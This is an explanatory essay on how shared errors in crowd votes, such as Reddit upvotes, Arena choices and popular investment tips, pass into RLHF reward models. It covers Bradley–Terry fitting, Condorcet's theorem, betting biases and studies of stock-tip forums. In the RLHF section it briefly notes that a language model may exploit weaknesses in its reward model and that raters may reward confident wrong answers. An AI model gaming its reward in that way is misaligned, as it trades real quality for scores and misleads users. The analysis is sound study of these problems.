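# Systematic errors in crowd votes and the reward models trained on them

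## What does it mean for a crowd-approved answer to be wrong?

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Votes are a cheap source of these judgments. Readers of forums such as Reddit upvote answers they like and downvote ones they don't, and visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, see two answers side by side and pick one. Vote-based preference data consists of pairs of answers in which the one voters preferred counts as better. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic used Reddit upvotes this way in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They chose forums for data quality, including one on personal finance and one on relationship advice.

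Voters sometimes make mistakes, and this becomes a problem when many of them make the same one. Collecting more votes won't correct a shared mistake, and a model trained on those votes can learn it.

### From votes to a trained model

Suppose a forum user has 10,000 dollars, needs it in a year for a house deposit, and asks whether to put it all into one company whose share price has doubled since spring. One reader advises buying now, before the price goes higher (answer A). Another advises leaving the money in a savings account (answer B). A hundred other readers each pick the answer they prefer, and 65 pick A. Suppose also that A is wrong, in a sense that will take some work to define.

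Voting on real forums is more complicated than in this simple case. Readers vote on each answer separately, and some who vote on one answer never see the other. The site displays each answer's net score (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one on Reddit). But the simple case is enough to show how a vote affects training.

A developer who wants training data from this vote records the question, the two answers and which of them won as a preference pair. The pair usually leaves out the margin, so a 65-to-35 win looks the same as a 99-to-1 win, although some methods, such as *VPO* (2024), use the vote counts to compute a target probability. The pair also leaves out whether the winner was right. Hugging Face's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset*, the description page of a large public collection of Reddit pairs, warns that the preferred answer is "not necessarily the more factual one". The winner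 only has to beat the other answer in the pair, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on how companies gather such pairs, so both answers can be wrong.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, standing for how much people would prefer that answer. Developers often start from an existing language model, remove its final layer and put in one that outputs a number, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in their survey of the statistics behind the method. To connect the numbers with the votes they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

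P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the question, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are their rewards. P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that a person comparing the answers prefers A. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and e is the constant 2.718…. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The probability that A wins rises to 0.73 if its reward is higher by 1, and to 0.88 if it is higher by 2.

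Fitting means adjusting the model's internal parameters until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), and it changes the parameters to lower the average penalty over the whole dataset. The penalty is 0.13 when the model scores the winner 2 above the loser, and 2.13 when it scores the loser 2 above the winner. In the example the winner is A, so fitting pushes A's reward up relative to B's.

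Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and no particular reward means "correct". The fitted model is built to score answers that nobody has voted on, so any features that were associated with winning in the old votes can raise the scores of new answers.

In the last stage the language model itself changes. It writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard version the algorithm tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

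average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The letter y stands for an answer that the language model π writes to question x. π₀ is the same language model as it was before this stage, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's, and τ is a positive number that sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues note, the language model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The penalty limits the distance. It has no way of telling a good reward from a mistaken one, so if the reward model scores answers like A too highly, the language model still moves towards them, only less far. (Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly. The votes supply the target there too.)

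### Random and systematic error

If 65 out of 100 voters choose A over B, it is much more likely that most readers prefer A than that the result was luck. If the whole readership were evenly split, a random hundred readers would give A 65 votes or more only about twice in a thousand tries. If most readers do prefer A, asking 10,000 of them would give something close to 65 per cent again, with a standard error of half a percentage point instead of nearly five. The larger vote would measure readers' preference more precisely, but it would not make B any more likely to win.

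It helps to write one voter's opinion of an answer as a sum:

opinion = quality + shared error + individual error

Individual errors come from things like a careless reading or a slip of the finger. If they are independent and have no overall direction, they are random error, and averaging shrinks them. With n voters, their typical size in the average falls by a factor of √n, so a hundred voters cut it to a tenth. Averaging does not shrink the shared error, because it is the same for everyone. When the shared error favours one answer over the other, it is a systematic error. A confident tone is one plausible source. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that people who label answers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If answer A sounds more confident than the other, that habit helps A with every voter who has it.

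Voting errors affect a comparison only when they favour one answer over the other. Voters who are generous to everything overrate A and B alike, so their generosity doesn't change which answer wins.

Reward models are fairly robust to random error. In the experiments of *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels picked the better answer 84.3 per cent of the time on RewardBench, a standard test where guessing would score about 50. Accuracy was 80.4 per cent with a quarter of the labels randomised, 72.2 with three quarters randomised, and 53.2 with all of them randomised. If coin flips replace a share ε of the labels, the chance that a label favours A goes from p to (1 − ε)p + ε/2. When p is above one half, the new chance is too, for any ε below 1. Random error therefore weakens the majority's preference without reversing it, whether the majority is right or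 wrong. In the 65-to-35 case, randomising a quarter of the votes would leave A at about 61 per cent.

The same experiments also included what the paper calls systematic shift noise, and accuracy barely changed (between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent). This does not show that all systematic error is harmless, because the shift was a calibration error in how raters used the scale, not a shared tendency to pick the worse answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) predicts that ordinary training will not remove a shared tendency of that kind, because the error has a consistent direction, and that the reward model is likely to absorb it. The prediction is based on the mathematics of fitting, and experiments are needed to show how large the effect is.

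Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, name three conditions under which disagreement is mostly random and adding up judgments recovers the signal: people understand the question in the same way, they hold stable views, and the way the question is asked does not distort their answers. They think many comparisons meet these conditions, especially where one answer is plainly better, but that value-laden questions often do not. Even "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. When they analysed two datasets of ratings and removed the raters who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency was systematic rather than random. Their raters were judging chatbot conversations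 for researchers, so the figures do not carry over to forum votes, but they are a reason not to assume that errors in human feedback cancel out by default.

### Three tests of wrongness

All of this assumes that A is wrong. The votes alone can't show this, because A won the vote. Calling A wrong requires a standard outside the vote, and some questions have none. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when asking which of two poems is better. If 65 out of 100 people prefer the first poem, there is little they could be mistaken about. Advice is different, because someone acts on it and is affected by the result.

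The most direct standard is a later outcome. The asker buys the shares, a year passes, and the money for the deposit is there or it isn't. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show how far approval and outcome can come apart. They trained one shopping chatbot on feedback that simulated customers gave at the end of a conversation, and another on feedback given after the simulated customers had found out how the purchase turned out. Then 200 people used one chatbot or the other to choose a product with hidden features. Right after deciding, the two groups were about equally satisfied, at 3.74 and 3.69 on a five-point scale. Once they learned whether the product met their requirements, users of the first chatbot dropped to 2.65, and the regret rate, which came from buyers' choices to keep or return the item, was 64 per cent. Users of the second stayed at 3.71, with regret at 23 per cent.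 Ratings at the moment of decision could not have told the bad adviser from the good one. (The purchases were hypothetical and the ratings individual, so this is a demonstration of the gap and no measure of how often forum votes fall into it.)

A single outcome proves little, though. Gambling a house deposit on shares is unwise even if they double in value, and a sensible investment can lose money in a bad year. The outcome test should therefore compare kinds of advice across many cases over a fixed period. In the running example, A is wrong in the sense that people who follow answers like it end up worse off, on average and in the bad cases, than people who follow answers like B.

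When outcomes are unavailable, researchers can ask qualified people to judge the answers. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *When AI Gives Advice*, using a Reddit forum on self-discipline. They recruited teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice, hid the source of each answer, and had them judge the most upvoted comments against answers by two OpenAI models. The raters ranked the models' answers higher, and the gap grew when the question was about long-term benefit. In any test of this kind, the lower-ranked answer may be worse than the alternative without being wrong. The value of the test also depends on how qualified the judges are, and Kumar and colleagues call their raters experts while conceding that they "may not technically be". An expert verdict is still an opinion, and it deserves more weight than the vote only where there is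 reason to think the experts know something that the voters don't.

The remaining standard is the asker's own judgment on reflection. An answer is wrong by this standard if the asker would reject it, given the relevant facts and time to think. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical paper, separates the preferences that people reveal by their behaviour from those they would have if they were rational and informed. A vote is at best a revealed preference, and on a forum it comes from a bystander who will not have to live with the advice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) brings the standard closer to a measurement by asking how far a person still supports a course of events when looking back. The result depends on when the person is asked, since someone may regret a break-up after a month and be grateful for it after two years.

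A deeper difficulty is that living with a decision changes the person who judges it. Someone who stays in an unhappy relationship may come to expect little and report being content. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people reconcile themselves to deprivation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that when someone's values change, and not just their information, there is no reason to consider the later preferences more rational than the earlier ones. Imagining an ideally informed asker avoids the problem of adaptation, but then somebody has to decide what the ideal includes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) lists the usual requirements (full information, rational reflection, no pressure, enough time) and observes that these are themselves preferences about preferences. The reflection test still gives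 a clear result when learning one plain fact would make the asker drop the advice at once, but it gets weaker the more the later self differs from the present one.

We can test investment advice by its outcomes because prices are public, returns come in a common unit, and a savings account or a broad index fund provides a comparison. Expert judgment and reflection still help, for instance in judging how much risk a particular asker can bear, but a long enough record of returns can show that a popular opinion about what makes money is wrong.

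A crowd-approved answer to a relationship question can usually be wrong in only two senses: qualified judges would advise against it, or the asker would reject it on reflection. Outcomes are rarely a usable test. Suppose 65 of 100 readers vote that the asker should leave a partner. If the asker leaves, nobody can observe what would have happened had they stayed. If they stay and the couple separates later, that may be a failure or a relief. The readers have also heard only one side of the story, and the askers who report back may differ from those who don't. A few consequences, such as violence, are clear enough to count as outcomes. In other cases, when qualified judges and the asker disagree, no later outcome can settle which of them is right.

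## Why can a large majority settle on the wrong answer?

The classic argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. A group votes on two answers, one of them right. The number of voters n is odd, so there are no ties. Each voter picks the right answer with the same probability p, and the votes are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then

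P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The sum covers every outcome in which more than half the voters are right. If p is above one half, P(n) rises with n and approaches 1. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right 63 per cent of the time with 11 voters, 84 per cent with 101, and 99.9 per cent with 1,001.

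By the same formula, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right with probability 0.45, accuracy is highest with a single voter, at 45 per cent, and falls to 37 per cent with 11 voters, about 16 per cent with 101, and 0.07 per cent with 1,001.

The probability p depends on the question as well as the person. People who are right about most things can still have a p below one half on a particular question if something they have in common misleads them. In the house deposit example, 65 readers in 100 preferred the risky shares, so p was about 0.35 for that question.

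### Correlation and bias

Real voters are not independent. They read the same news and pick up the same rules of thumb. Suppose that one voter's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match). The variance of the average of n judgments is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the second term shrinks as the crowd grows. An independent crowd with the same variance would have

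n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

members. With a correlation of 0.1, then, 101 voters are worth about 9 independent ones, 1,001 are worth 9.9, and no crowd is ever worth more than 10. This limits majorities too. Take voters who are right 55 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.1 between their votes, and let the share of right votes vary from question to question roughly along a bell curve. An enormous crowd of them is right on only about 62 per cent of questions, which nine independent voters could match.

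Correlated errors can favour the right answer on one question and the wrong one on the next. A shared bias always pushes the same way. If every judgment is off by an amount b on average, the expected squared error of the crowd's average is

b² + σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

and b² stays the same whatever n is.

When a crowd averages numerical estimates, its expected squared error is never larger than that of a randomly chosen member, which is b² + σ². *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) measures a crowd's wisdom by that kind of gap between individual and crowd error. A majority vote, however, can do worse than a randomly chosen voter, because it turns each voter's slight lean toward the wrong answer into a near-certain error for the group, as it did with p = 0.45.

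Large crowds can also do worse than small ones when voters rely partly on shared information and partly on their own. The biologists Kao and Couzin modelled animal groups in this position in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014), and National Geographic reports that groups of 5 to 20 made better decisions than an infinitely large crowd. In an invented example, 40 per cent of readers follow a news story that is right 65 per cent of the time, and the other 60 per cent judge independently and are right 70 per cent of the time. When the story is wrong, only 42 per cent of a large crowd (0.6 × 0.7) votes for the right answer, so the crowd is wrong whenever the story is, and right 65 per cent of the time. A single reader picked at random is right 68 per cent of the time, and a group of five 74 per cent, because a small group sometimes has too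 few of the story's followers to decide the result.

### Intuitions that point the same way

Sports betting is a clear example of a bias that most people share. Bookmakers handicap the stronger team, the favourite, with a point spread. If the spread is 6.5 points, a bet on the favourite pays only if the favourite wins by more than that. When the spread is accurate, a bet on either team is equally likely to win.

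In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) report an experiment in which fans wagered more than 20,000 dollars over a whole season of American football. The spreads put favourites at a disadvantage, so the underdog was the better bet. The fans still picked favourites more often, even when they knew about the disadvantage, and this bias grew as they gained experience over the season. The researchers suggest that the fans explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced their reliance on intuition.

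In Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, Simmons explains the bias towards favourites. People first answer an easier question, who will win the game. The favourite usually will, and people rarely talk themselves out of a first impression. Simmons saw the same habit in a contest at the Wharton business school, where every colleague he competed against picked significantly more favourites than underdogs. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, cite a fantasy football league with thousands of players in which the crowd chose the favourite in over 90 per cent of games, although favourites and underdogs were equally likely to beat the spread.

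When fans in the football experiment estimated the difference in points between the teams, instead of choosing a side against the spread, their predictions were unbiased and more accurate. They evidently knew enough about football to predict well, but being asked to choose a side had kept them from using that knowledge. A vote between two answers also asks people to choose, so it could have the same effect.

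Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, tested the explanation on basketball. They gave 248 people statistics on unnamed teams from 44 games, with each person judging 11 games. On separate trials, people predicted who would win and who would win against the spread. They chose the favourite against the spread 64.4 per cent of the time, and the majority did so in 34 of the 44 games. The faster people could name the likely winner of a game, the more of them backed the favourite against the spread (a correlation of −0.36 between response time and choice). The spreads were meant to be neutral, but favourites beat them in 26 games, so the bias did little harm here. However, the size of the majority for the favourite had no reliable relation to which side won. The football experiment, with its tilted spreads, is better evidence that the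 bias can do harm.

More participants do not seem to dilute the preference. In data on real football wagers, Shank, in *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, finds that the favourite's share of bets rises as more bettors take part. (Popular games may simply attract more casual bettors, so this is weak evidence that crowd size itself does anything.)

The house-deposit question has a similar structure. It is easy to judge whether the company is doing well, but much harder to judge whether its shares will rise further after already doubling in price. A reader can answer the first question while believing they have answered the second.

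Weighting votes by confidence probably won't correct a majority that is wrong. *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) found that more confident people were more likely to be right on general-knowledge questions that most people answered correctly, but more likely to be wrong on those that most people answered incorrectly. For example, if two people are asked whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

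*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) tested group decisions made without discussion. People answered alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired them on paper and, for each question, took the more confident member's answer. In a task of spotting which of two displays contained an odd item, 19 such pairs scored 69.9 per cent, against 67.8 for the better member of each pair. The next tasks, comparing the lengths of lines and the areas of shapes, deliberately included many items that most people get wrong. On the items most people got right, the more confident answers scored 85.9 per cent and the better member 82.5. On the items most people got wrong, the more confident answers scored 19.9 per cent and the better member 26.6, while the less confident answers would have scored 31.9.

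Koriat proposes that people consult a few considerations from a pool they largely share, and feel confident when those considerations agree. Suppose people are asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and 70 per cent of what comes to mind favours Sydney. If each person draws three considerations at random and goes with the majority of them, 78 per cent will answer Sydney, even if nobody knows what anyone else answered. Among those who answer Sydney, 44 per cent have drawn three considerations that all agree, compared with 12.5 per cent of those who answer Canberra. The people who are wrong feel surer because their considerations agree more often.

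Koriat picked the misleading items on purpose, so the results can't show how common such questions are. They do show that confidence is a poor alarm when one comes up. Talking it over doesn't reliably help either: Simoiu and colleagues describe later work by Koriat in which group discussion improved accuracy when individuals were better than chance and reduced it when they were worse. (The surprisingly popular rule, which compares the votes with voters' own predictions of the vote, is an attempt to get around this problem.)

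### Hard questions mixed with easy ones

A forum gets both easy questions, where a voter's probability p of being right is above one half, and hard ones, where it is below. Nobody labels them in advance. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, applied Condorcet's theorem to this mixture using mathematics and simulations, and extended the work in a 2018 paper. They found that moderate-sized groups do best overall if easy questions are more common than hard ones and p is further above one half on the easy questions than below it on the hard ones.

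In the table's example, voters are right 80 per cent of the time on easy questions and 40 per cent on hard ones, and four questions in five are easy.

| Voters | Majority right, easy questions | Majority right, hard questions | Majority right, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| 7 | 97% | 29% | 83% |
| 11 | 99% | 25% | 84% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 80% |
| 1,001 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

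Beyond about a dozen voters, accuracy barely improves on the easy questions and keeps falling on the hard ones. The best group size depends on the numbers chosen, but the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic is a professor, gives five to seven voters as typical for realistic mixtures of easy and hard questions.

The small group's advantage comes from luck, though. When most people are wrong about a hard question, a few people drawn at random will sometimes still have a majority who are right. Its members understand the questions no better than the large crowd does, and another small group could easily give the opposite answer. Limiting the number of votes would make a set of preference pairs a little more accurate in this example, but it would also add random error. The large crowd is still more accurate than a single voter, at 80 per cent compared with 72.

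### How often the crowd is right

Experiments built around misleading questions make crowds look bad, but *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) argues that their good reputation is also an illusion, because people retell the successes and forget the failures. In its experiments, a crowd underestimated the length of a paper strip by only 1.8 per cent, but the number of pages in a book by 28.4 per cent.

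Simoiu and colleagues dealt with this problem by sampling. Nearly a hundred students found collections of questions in 50 subject areas and drew 20 at random from each. The questions ranged from the species of a tree to the population of a country. About 1,700 people gave some 510,000 answers. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice questions.

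The crowd beat the typical individual. On a single question, its answer ranked on average at the 66th percentile of individual answers for numerical questions and the 60th for multiple choice. Over the 20 questions in a subject, it ranked at the 86th and 87th percentiles respectively, because even good individuals did badly on some questions and the crowd was more consistent. A developer who needs thousands of labels and doesn't know whom to trust will therefore usually do better with the crowd than with one person picked at random.

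The same experiment gives a rough error rate of 28 per cent. The most popular option was right on 72 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would have scored about 25 per cent. When people could see the most popular answers so far, it was right on only 67 per cent, which matters for forums with visible scores. The researchers had screened out questions that everybody would get right, so ordinary questions might give a lower error rate. The questions were also mostly factual, so the 28 per cent is not an estimate for advice.

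### What a reliable majority needs

The most important condition for a reliable majority vote is that the average voter is more likely to be right than wrong on that kind of question, whatever their record on other subjects. Voters tend to fail this condition when a wrong answer is quick and attractive and the correct one takes an extra step, such as judging whether a favourite will win by more than the point spread. Repeated feedback may not help, since the football fans' predictions got worse over a season even though they saw the results.

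Independence helps a crowd only if its voters are right more than half the time. If they are right 45 per cent of the time, a huge independent crowd is almost always wrong, while a huge crowd whose votes have a correlation of 0.1 is still right on about 38 per cent of questions. Recruiting more varied voters is useful when they bring knowledge that makes the crowd's members right more often. If they all share the same mistaken intuition, making their other errors more independent makes the wrong result more certain.

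A crowd's accuracy also depends on how knowledge is spread among its members. Simoiu and colleagues found that some people were consistently better than the crowd at estimating the populations of countries, and a developer who could identify them should prefer their answers. Nobody was consistently expert at estimating retail prices, and across all the questions the crowd outperformed nearly everyone. The form of the question also matters, since the fans who went wrong when choosing sides did well when estimating points.

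A large majority can form even when the average voter is more likely to be wrong than right. On Koriat's misleading questions about lines and shapes, about three in four people chose the wrong answer, a margin that would look decisive in a forum vote.

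## Does popular investment advice lose money?

Investors may have to wait years to find out whether they were right, rather than days like football bettors. But share prices are public, so researchers can check what happened to the shares that a crowd recommended.

When the whole market is rising, even poor tips can make money. A fair test compares a recommended share's return with that of similar shares over the same period. The difference is called the abnormal return, or alpha. If a share gains 3 per cent in a month while shares with similar risks gain 4, its abnormal return is −1 per cent. By this measure, popular tips have done badly on some sites and well on others, and on one Reddit forum they may have lost their value within a few months.

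### Advisers with negative skill

Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, analysed 72 million messages by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a social network where anyone can post short messages about shares. Bloomberg software had rated each message as positive, negative or neutral about a share. The researchers calculated the share's abnormal return over the next 20 trading days (about a month). Gains after positive messages and losses after negative ones counted in the adviser's favour. The average adviser scored −0.67 per cent a month.

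An individual adviser's score mixes skill with luck, so the researchers treated it as a sum:

measured return = true skill + luck

The researchers assumed that luck follows a bell curve centred on zero and estimated its width for each adviser from how much the results of that person's tips varied. If nobody had any skill, about 5 per cent of advisers would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. But 19.5 per cent passed, so luck alone can't explain the results. The researchers then searched for the mix of true skill levels that, combined with luck, made the observed scores most likely. They allowed for a group with exactly zero skill, two groups above zero and two below.

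| Group | Share of advisers | Average monthly abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Very skilled | 5.1% | +8.14% |
| Skilled | 23.5% | +1.49% |
| Unskilled | 16.6% | 0% |
| Negative skill | 45.5% | −1.19% |
| Very negative skill | 9.3% | −9.15% |

The paper sums this up as 28 per cent skilled, 17 per cent unskilled and 55 per cent "antiskilled", meaning that their tips do worse than chance. It puts the abnormal return from following skilled advisers at up to 2.6 per cent a month, and from following antiskilled ones at −2.3 per cent. (The rows of the table average out to slightly larger figures, 2.7 and −2.5.)

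The 55 per cent figure depends partly on the model. The researchers assumed that small amounts of negative skill are more common than large ones, which implies that about a third of the largest group costs its followers less than half a percentage point a month. Advice that loses so little is hard to distinguish from useless advice. It is also hard to tell which group a particular adviser belongs to, and fewer than 3 per cent were unambiguously skilled. The negative average is more certain because it appears in the raw scores, before any modelling.

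Advisers with more followers were less likely to be skilled. Kakhbod and colleagues used follower counts from February 2018, after the last message in their sample, so the counts already exclude any readers who had learned that an adviser was bad and stopped following.

How often advisers post seems to explain much of this. Advisers who posted 1 per cent more messages had about 0.7 per cent more followers, and frequent posters were less likely to be skilled. Advisers with a more positive tone also had slightly more followers and were less likely to be skilled. Antiskilled advisers also tended to recommend shares that had just gone up, but this doesn't explain their popularity, because advisers who did so had slightly fewer followers once the researchers accounted for their other habits.

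Kakhbod and colleagues suggest that followers value visibility and entertainment as well as good advice. In their mathematical model, a bad adviser who gains more from each follower, relative to the cost of keeping them engaged, can overtake a good one and stay ahead. Some of the pattern may also arise simply because people who post constantly are easier to come across.

### Wallstreetbets before and after GameStop

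The Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets, where people discuss high-risk bets on shares, is closer to the data that AI developers collect, because its readers vote on posts. In posts labelled "due diligence", the author has researched a company and argues for buying or selling its shares. *Place Your Bets?* (Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues, 2024) examines about 5,000 of these posts from July 2018 to June 2021.

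Until the end of 2020, the posts predicted share returns and later news about the companies' earnings. In a 2023 draft of the paper, as reported by the investment firm Alpha Architect, each additional buy recommendation was associated with a 5.17 per cent higher return over the following month, or 2.33 per cent higher excluding GameStop and the cinema chain AMC.

The GameStop squeeze followed in January 2021. Professional investors had bet heavily that shares in GameStop, a video game retailer, would fall. They had borrowed shares and sold them, planning to buy them back at a lower price. Users of the forum bought the shares in large numbers, and the price rose. Many of the professionals then had to buy shares back to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. The price rose from 17.35 dollars on 5 January to a peak of 483 dollars on 28 January. The forum gained millions of subscribers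 that month, and its research posts no longer predicted returns over the next five months.

The posts changed after the squeeze. According to the draft, the fraction that focused on pushing a price up by buying together rose by 165 per cent, and the fraction about attention-grabbing shares rose by 75 per cent. Buy recommendations made up 88 per cent of research posts over the whole period and 95 per cent after the squeeze. Bradley and colleagues found that the loss of predictive value was concentrated in the posts about price pressure and attention-grabbing shares. They think the squeeze changed the forum's culture. People who joined because of its spectacular success had reason to overestimate the strategy behind it.

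Some doubt remains about how good the earlier posts were. Wildi's 2024 master's thesis, *Is there good investment advice on r/wallstreetbets?*, used a stricter selection of posts. Wildi read every candidate post, dropped about 40 per cent for reasons such as giving no specific argument, and kept 3,650. Before 2021, the remaining buy recommendations had no detectable relation to returns over four weeks. In 2021, they were associated with returns about 3 per cent lower, or about 4 per cent lower excluding GameStop and three other shares that the forum had driven up. Wildi started measuring returns a day after each post, so the results leave out any gain in the first few hours. That might explain part of the disagreement with Bradley and colleagues, but the two studies also selected posts differently.

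The forum's recommendations as a whole look worse than its research posts did before 2021. Alpha Architect also describes a study by Chacon, Morillon and Wang of about 221,000 buy and sell recommendations from 2012 to early 2021. A strategy that bought the recommended shares and bet against the others earned no reliable abnormal return, whether it held its positions for a day or a year. The results were similar when the researchers left out 2021.

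Popular recommendations can produce large gains. Reichenbach and Walther (2023), in *Financial recommendations on Reddit, stock returns and cumulative prospect theory*, simulated an investor who bought every recommended share each day on three Reddit finance forums, putting more money into shares with more posts. Held for a year, these purchases gained 31 per cent on average, against 15 per cent for the market. But the one-year results varied about four times as much as the market's, and the worst was a loss of 80 per cent, so the average is a poor guide for somebody who needs the money in a year. Adjusted for risk, the abnormal returns were indistinguishable from zero over short periods and clearly negative over long ones.

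The most favourable result for the forum comes from Buz and de Melo (2023). *Democratization of Retail Trading* compared the forum's recommendations with more than 16,000 by analysts at large investment banks, and found that the forum's average returns rivalled those of the best banks. However, it considered only companies that were in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in March 2022, while the recommendations went back to 2018. Some of those companies were in the index because they had grown so much in the meantime, which inflates the returns of early recommendations. The banks' recommendations came from the same list, so the comparison with the banks is more informative than the returns themselves. The list also left out many of the small, volatile companies that are most popular on the forum.

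### Crowds that did better

Seeking Alpha publishes longer articles about shares after an editorial board has vetted them. Kakhbod and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that the opinions in these articles predicted returns, and a 2022 paper by Dim, which found that 56 per cent of the contributors had skill, twice the proportion on StockTwits. They conclude that sites with more selective membership have more informative content, though they also cite one working paper in which StockTwits users did better.

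The readers of Seeking Alpha seem to recognise good authors. *Crowds on Wall Street* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) compared about 410,000 Seeking Alpha articles with 12.7 million StockTwits messages. Neither collection was much use as a whole, since the opinions pointed in the right direction at most about 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then ranked authors by how many comments they had received in the previous year and simulated trading on the opinions of those at the top. On Seeking Alpha, this strategy gained 108 per cent over eight years, while the S&P 500 gained 48 per cent. Ranking authors by comments worked better than ranking them by the past accuracy of their tips. On StockTwits, the same method gained 54.5 per cent over about four years, less than the index's 64.1 per cent.

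This is good evidence that a crowd's reactions can point to better investment advice, but the size of the gain is doubtful. The simulation ignored trading fees, and the comparison with the index did not adjust for risk. The price data also lacked many companies that had disappeared through mergers or bankruptcy, so some of the worst recommendations may be missing from the results. Editing may not explain the difference, since most of the readers and authors who answered a survey had more than ten years of investing experience.

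In research on Robinhood, a commission-free trading app, the returns on popular shares depend on how popularity is measured. Alpha Architect lists a 2022 study of Robinhood users by Barber and colleagues among three that found that such investors chase shares with extreme price moves and heavy trading, and that this herding leads to negative abnormal returns. But Reichenbach and Walther cite work by Welch in which a portfolio of everything Robinhood users held earned positive abnormal returns. Both findings can be true, because the shares people rush into on a given day may not be representative of everything they own.

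### Votes come before returns

Readers usually upvote a share tip before anyone can know whether it was good. Reddit's ranking pushes older posts down quickly, as Reichenbach and Walther point out, so most of the voting has to happen early. At that point, readers can judge how well the poster argues and see what the price has done lately, but they can't yet know whether the tip will make money.

Even when results arrive, luck makes them hard to interpret. Tips from the largest group of advisers on StockTwits lose an average of 1.19 per cent a month, but the median standard error of an adviser's measured return is about 2.86 percentage points. A typical adviser whose tips truly lose 1.19 per cent a month therefore has about a one in three chance of appearing to beat the benchmark over the whole sample. Readers would need a record about 23 times as long for the loss to reach two standard errors.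 This noise also makes it harder to weight advisers by their track records.

Noise makes votes unreliable, and optimism also biases them in favour of buying. In Wildi's sample, 77 per cent of research posts recommended buying. Wang and colleagues found that the overall opinion of the market on StockTwits was almost always positive, so an investor who followed it would have bought the index and kept it. Kakhbod and colleagues found that antiskilled advisers were consistently more positive than skilled ones. Anyone who owns a share has a reason to welcome good news about it, and a forum about buying shares attracts many people who own them.

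Readers' buying can also make a bad tip look good for a while. If enough of them act on a recommendation, they push the price up, and early buyers report profits that seem to confirm the argument. GameStop is the extreme case. Reichenbach and Walther's results fit the same pattern on a smaller scale, with no clear loss at first and a clear one later. Someone who votes a week after the post may therefore be worse informed than someone who votes at once, because they can mistake a price rise caused partly by the forum's own buying for evidence about the company.

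People also often recommend or discuss a share after its price has already moved. Wildi tracked abnormal returns over the 14 trading days before and after each post that mentioned a share. On average, these returns built up until the day of the post and then dropped quickly, and the pattern was similar for positive and negative posts. In the house-deposit example, the share price had doubled before anyone recommended buying, and a forum would be most likely to discuss a share after such a rise.

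Some voters may not be making a mistake. Reichenbach and Walther applied cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice in which people give too much weight to small chances of a large gain. Under that model, the Reddit portfolio was more attractive than the market, despite its poor return for the risk. A member of r/wallstreetbets who upvotes a long shot may know the odds and enjoy the gamble. The label in a preference pair doesn't record the voter's reason, so a developer who trains on that vote treats one person's taste for gambling as a judgment about what someone else should do with a deposit.

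### Followers, mentions and upvotes

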